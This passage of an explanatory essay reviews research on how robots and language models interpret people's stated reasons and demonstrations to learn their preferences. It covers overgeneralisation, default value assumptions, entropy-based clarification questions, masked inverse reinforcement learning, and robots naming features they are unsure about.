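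The most direct test would give each person two robots, one trained on the measured causes of their choices and the other on their stated reasons. The person would pick one from a written description, live with each for a week without knowing which was which, and then pick again. If they still preferred the robot trained on their reasons, that would be good evidence for following stated reasons even when those reasons fail to predict choices. If they preferred its description but picked the other robot after living with both, their robot should be trained on the causes of their choices instead.

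## How machines misread explanations, and what catches the errors

Even when people know their own reasons, a robot can misunderstand them. Suppose the coffee drinker really did choose A because of the laptop. The explanation "B went too close to my laptop" is then true, but the robot still has to work out whether anything else matters, which other objects need the same care, and what the person is worried about.

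### Four ways to misread one sentence

A robot may assume that a person doesn't care about the features they leave out of an explanation. Peng and colleagues build this assumption into their method, which swaps unmentioned features between two options to create new comparisons. If the robot tracks four features and the person mentions one, a single real comparison produces seven invented ones.

Some of the invented comparisons can be false. Suppose a person prefers a trip that stays 30 cm from the laptop with the cup level to one that passes 10 cm from it with the cup tilted. The extra 20 cm is worth 2 points to them and a level cup is worth 5, but they mention only the laptop. Swapping the tilt creates a comparison in which a tilted cup 30 cm away beats a level cup 10 cm away, though this person would prefer the level cup by 3 points. A person's silence about a feature is better evidence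 that it doesn't matter when the robot has asked which features mattered, as this method does, than when somebody makes a passing complaint. But even people who try to list everything leave things out, as the business students studied by Bond and colleagues did.

The robot may also apply the reason too widely, for example by keeping away from every electronic device. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this error in chatbots. When they put feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" into a model's instructions, the model also applied it where it was irrelevant. To fix this, they had GPT-4 write requests that the feedback covers and others that only look similar, and added unrelated requests from an existing dataset. If a user wants only code in reply to specific Python questions, for example, the feedback covers a request to write a Python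 program but not a question about Python's popularity. Training the model to change its answers only to the covered requests reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, and the model still followed the feedback about as well. However, the method relies on GPT-4 to judge what the feedback covers, and GPT-4 may be wrong about, for example, whether somebody minds coffee near a calculator.

A robot can apply a person's reason too narrowly or too broadly, and avoiding one error can easily cause the other. A robot that applies the reason too narrowly will protect a laptop from coffee but still carry coffee over the tablet beside it. With the earlier methods that Stephan and colleagues tested, the better a model followed feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where the feedback didn't apply.

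Finally, the robot may guess a motive that the speaker left out. Most people who mention coffee and a laptop are probably worried about spills, so a language model is likely to assume that this person is too. But the speaker could be the office worker from earlier, who doesn't want the robot's camera to see medical records on the screen. One well-chosen question could expose each misreading of the remark.

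| Misreading | What the robot offers | What the robot expects | What the person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop matters | 10 cm more clearance for 20 more seconds | The extra clearance | The faster trip |
| All electronics matter | A short route past a calculator, or a detour | The detour | The short route |
| Only this laptop matters | A short route past a tablet showing the same records, or a detour | The short route | The detour |
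| The worry is spilled coffee | A short route past the laptop with an empty cup, or a detour | The short route | The detour |

All four answers would take about half a minute at the speed of White and colleagues' participants. Choosing the questions is harder, because a robot that is sure calculators matter has no reason to ask about a trip past one.

### What language models assume about people

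A language model's assumptions do little harm if they fit the person. An early test of that fit was fairly encouraging. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gave models the questions from three earlier studies of how people judge robots. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of the studies (0.82 and 0.83), but no model did well in the third. Those models are now several generations old.

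*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) compared newer models with 100 people. The participants read descriptions of situations at home and chose what a companion robot should do. For example, a robot whose owner is upset but busy working could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Participants also marked which actions would be appropriate and which would not. Each person judged about 40 of the 210 situations. Seven language models answered the same questions while playing 16 personalities, which produced 23,520 responses.

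The best predictor of people's first choices was a vote among the 16 personalities played by one model, GPT-5.6-sol. It matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time and picked something that person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time. Picking at random would match the first choice 10.3% of the time and pick something inappropriate 37.3% of the time.

The 41% is better than it seems, because people disagreed so much that even the most popular human choice in each situation matched only 49.1% of first choices. When the questionnaire repeated one situation, 56 of 99 people also changed their own first choice. The model therefore predicted the typical person fairly well, but a robot would have to learn about the individual to do much better.

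The models' answers also varied less than people's. With equal numbers of responses, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, compared with 2.06 to 3.46 for the models. The models chose quiet presence more often, in 17.9% to 32.6% of cases compared with 15.4% for people. A robot that uses the models' answers as defaults when it doesn't know what a person prefers will tend to treat unusual people as if they were typical. The study didn't give the models any explanations from the people they were predicting, so it doesn't show how well an explanation would correct these defaults.

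*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, June 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers built 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, a robot finds water spilled in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall, and must decide whether to mop the floor or comfort her. Language models wrote the scenes and labelled each action with the value it puts first. The researchers then tested ten models that can read both images and text, most of them small enough to run on a robot.

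By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines, and tended to neglect privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65.3% to 79.7% of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when it conflicted, which is about as good as picking at random (roughly 20%).

Even when the models identified an action's value correctly, they chose correctly in only 15.9% to 29.3% of the conflicting cases, so failure to recognize which action served the requested value doesn't fully explain their errors. These models neglect privacy by default, and explicitly asking for it may not help the office worker with the medical records.

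Training can reduce the problem. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on their scenes, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8%. But the test scenes came from the same source as the training scenes. On a separate test with written answers to everyday questions, accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%. The largest commercial models, which the study didn't include, may also follow such instructions better.

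### Guessing the hidden reason and asking when unsure

One way to catch a wrong assumption is to have the language model estimate its uncertainty and ask the person when that uncertainty is high. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to reasons that people show in their behaviour but don't mention.

Suppose a person steers a robot carrying a can to a bin. They take it straight across a shirt on the floor, but around a drill. The instruction "throw away the can" doesn't explain the difference. The program looks for unexplained differences like this between pairs of demonstrations, then asks GPT-4 what hidden preferences could explain them and how likely each one is.

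To decide whether to trust the answer, the program calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

entropy = −sum of (probability × log₂ probability)

If the model assigns a 90% probability to "avoid electronics" and 10% to one alternative, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Three equally likely explanations would give 1.58 bits. The researchers set the threshold at 1.0. The program accepts the most likely explanation when the entropy is below that, but the person has to say what they want when it is above. GPT-4 then uses the preference to list the objects that matter, and the robot learns from images with everything else blanked out.

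One of the researchers' three hypotheses was that guessing hidden preferences would help robots handle new scenes. The results in nine simulated tasks were mostly in the expected direction, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four, and each test used just five scenes.

The researchers also expected people to find describing a preference easier than picking the relevant features from a list. Twelve participants reported that describing took less effort and was much less frustrating. Finally, the researchers expected asking to work better than guessing when preferences were personal, such as a favourite food. Robots that learned from people's answers did succeed more often than those that relied on the model's guesses. But the researchers had chosen the threshold for asking after looking at the entropy on these same kinds of tasks, so we don't know how well it would identify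 the right moments to ask in other tasks.

After demonstrations with a drill, a real four-legged robot using the method also went round a laptop, which it had never seen in training. A narrow reading would have missed this generalisation. The detour was correct because the researchers had decided in advance that the imaginary user wanted to avoid electronics. A user avoiding the drill because of its sharp bit would have found the detour pointless.

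This check requires a set of demonstrations from the person and sometimes a sentence. It can reveal a concern the person never mentioned, as long as it changes how they move. It doesn't reliably prevent the other three errors. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is among its guesses, not whether any of them is right, so if the model is confidently wrong about an unusual person, the system will never ask that person a question. The same model also decides which objects count as electronics, and can include too many or too few.

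### Using words and movements to explain each other

A person who says "stay away" while guiding a robot arm has left out what to stay away from. The movement alone is also ambiguous, because someone who steers round a laptop may only want to pass close to the person beside it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use each to interpret the other. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour.)

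The program gives GPT-5 the person's words, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, the model can expand "stay away" to "stay away from the laptop". If several expansions fit, it returns them all. GPT-4o then produces a mask, which marks each of the 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or irrelevant to the expanded instruction. These numbers include the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person.

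The robot learns a reward function that makes the demonstrations likely, with an added penalty for relying on irrelevant numbers. To calculate this penalty, the program changes one irrelevant number at random and sees how far the reward moves:

masking penalty = sum of |reward after the change − reward before it|

For example, suppose GPT-4o has marked the table's height as irrelevant. If changing the height moves the reward from 3.0 to 3.4, the penalty rises by 0.4. Changing the laptop's position adds no penalty, even if the reward falls from 3.0 to 1.5, because the laptop is relevant.

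A simpler method sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, the robot loses all information about the laptop's position, and no number of demonstrations can restore it. Masked IRL uses a penalty instead, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mark. In simulation, the simpler method did poorly with masks from a language model, while Masked IRL did not.

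To test the clarification step, the researchers gave the program vague commands such as "stay close" or just "table". Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The accompanying table shows how good the masks were for different kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that really were | Share of relevant numbers that the model found |
|---|---|---|
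| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified using the demonstration | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers but also lost a few relevant ones, presumably because the model sometimes picked the wrong object. Losing a relevant number is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then pushes the robot to ignore something the person cares about.

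Masked IRL trained on clarified instructions was on average 21.4% more accurate on new preferences than an older method trained on the vague ones. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run. In tests with clear instructions, the older method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Masked IRL also did better on a physical arm, where its choices fell short of the best available by 44.8% less than the older method's did. The 1,200 real demonstrations came from two experts, who may have moved the arm more consistently than an ordinary owner would.

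The person has to guide the arm by hand but doesn't have to answer further questions. The robot's guess about a missing object has to fit the movement, so the robot is less likely to use its own default. The guess can still be wrong, and the person gets no chance to correct it.

The method also treats what a person leaves unmentioned as unimportant to them, to some extent, because it penalises reliance on anything the instruction doesn't seem to cover. Hwang and colleagues' test of vague commands couldn't show how much harm this does, because the simulated person only cared about one thing at a time. The experiments also don't show how far the robot would generalise from a reason, since each scene contained the same three things to avoid or approach: a table, a laptop and a person.

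### Robots that name what they don't know

In the remaining two methods, the robot explains and the person supplies the data. Both directly address demonstrations in which a person neglects something they care about, which is equivalent to leaving it out of an explanation.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, describe why a robot can't detect this neglect from its usual estimate of the weights. They assume that people are more likely to demonstrate a trajectory when this total is higher:

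sum over all features of (attention × weight × feature)

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, the laptop adds nothing to the total, whatever its weight. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop but was busy keeping the cup level gives the same demonstrations as someone who doesn't care about it at all, so the feature is underspecified.

The robot can at least identify which features might be affected. Suppose a person's three demonstrations pass 58, 60 and 62 cm from the laptop. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is 4, which suggests that the person was controlling the distance. If the demonstrations pass at 10, 40 and 70 cm, the variance is 900, and the person was either indifferent or not paying attention. What counts as a large spread differs between features, so the program compares the spread of each feature with the spread produced by simulated people who do or don't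 try to control it.

The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. It learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mainly from the old ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. They knew the four goals in advance, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether naming a feature helps, not whether the robot can identify the right one. Each person taught the robot in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after hearing what it was unsure about.

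The results supported the researchers' main hypothesis, that naming the feature would lead to a better reward function. On a scale where 0 is the worst available behaviour and 1 the best, the robot's behaviour improved by 0.021 on average when it named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people watched the robot first. People who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. All three changes are small.

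Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot used the demonstrations rather than from the demonstrations themselves. When the researchers treated old and new demonstrations equally, the robot got worse by 0.017, even though it had named the feature. When they gave the new demonstrations special treatment in all three teaching methods, the methods no longer differed significantly. Because the robot had named the laptop, it knew what the person was attending to and could interpret the new demonstrations accordingly.

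The results didn't support the other two hypotheses. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and people didn't prefer it overall. Five liked it best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two wanted no guidance.

People also misread the robot. Some took its uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than before. Others thought they should stay as far away as possible. Participants became less careful about whatever the robot hadn't named. When it asked about distance to people, the spread in their distances from the laptop was more than three times as large as with no guidance. It would be wrong for the robot to infer from this that they didn't care about the laptop, which is another reason to rely on the old demonstrations for the other features.

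Each answer required three demonstrations of about 17 seconds, so the check takes roughly a minute of moving the arm. It helps when a person's explanation leaves something out, but the robot still depends on a language model's assumptions about what matters. Before looking for neglected features, the program asks GPT-5.2 which ones a typical person would consider necessary and tells it to leave out any that are doubtful. The simulated table also held a bowl and an apple, which the researchers treated as irrelevant. If someone minds coffee dripping on their fruit and the model leaves fruit out, the robot will never ask about it. Asking about the laptop also tells the robot nothing about tablets or calculators, so it could still apply the answer too widely or too narrowly.

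### Asking for comparisons instead

In October, the same three researchers replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons that target the neglected features. Merker and colleagues' 12 participants each answered both ordinary and targeted questions, each type with and without an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. The table compares the October hypotheses with those from May.

| Hypothesis | May: demonstrations | October: comparisons |
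|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions improve the learned reward | Not tested | Supported |
| Naming the feature improves the learned reward | Supported | Supported |
| Naming the feature makes teaching easier | Not supported | Supported |
| Naming the feature helps people understand the questions | Not tested | Supported |
| Naming the feature helps people express what the robot needs to learn | Not tested | Not supported |
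| People prefer the robot to name the feature | Not supported | Not supported |

Comparisons were much less physically tiring than demonstrations. On a workload survey scored out of 100, people rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8, while those in the May study rated that of demonstrations at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the two groups were small and made up of different people, so that difference could be chance.

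However, the October method can mistake silence for indifference in a new way. After naming a feature, the robot assumes that the person's choice depends only on that feature. Suppose it asks the coffee drinker to focus on the laptop, then offers two trips, one of which passes 10 cm farther from the laptop but takes 12 seconds longer. The extra distance is worth 1 point to them and the delay is worth minus 3, so they will pick the faster trip if they weigh both as usual. The robot will then infer that they like having coffee near the laptop. This could easily happen, since one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

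If the robot also misdiagnoses a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and behaves worse until it has enough answers to replace that estimate. This happened in some of the simulations. The user study avoided this by giving the robot the correct diagnosis. As in May, the robot relies on a language model to decide which features are worth asking about, and it doesn't ask which other objects a reason covers.

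In their May paper, Merker and colleagues suggest a quicker first step, naming the uncertain feature and asking whether it matters before collecting any data. The robot could ask the coffee drinker, "Do you mind how long the trip takes?" A yes would take about a second and would stop the robot from treating their silence about time as indifference. The robot would still need comparisons to find out how many seconds they would give up for the laptop.
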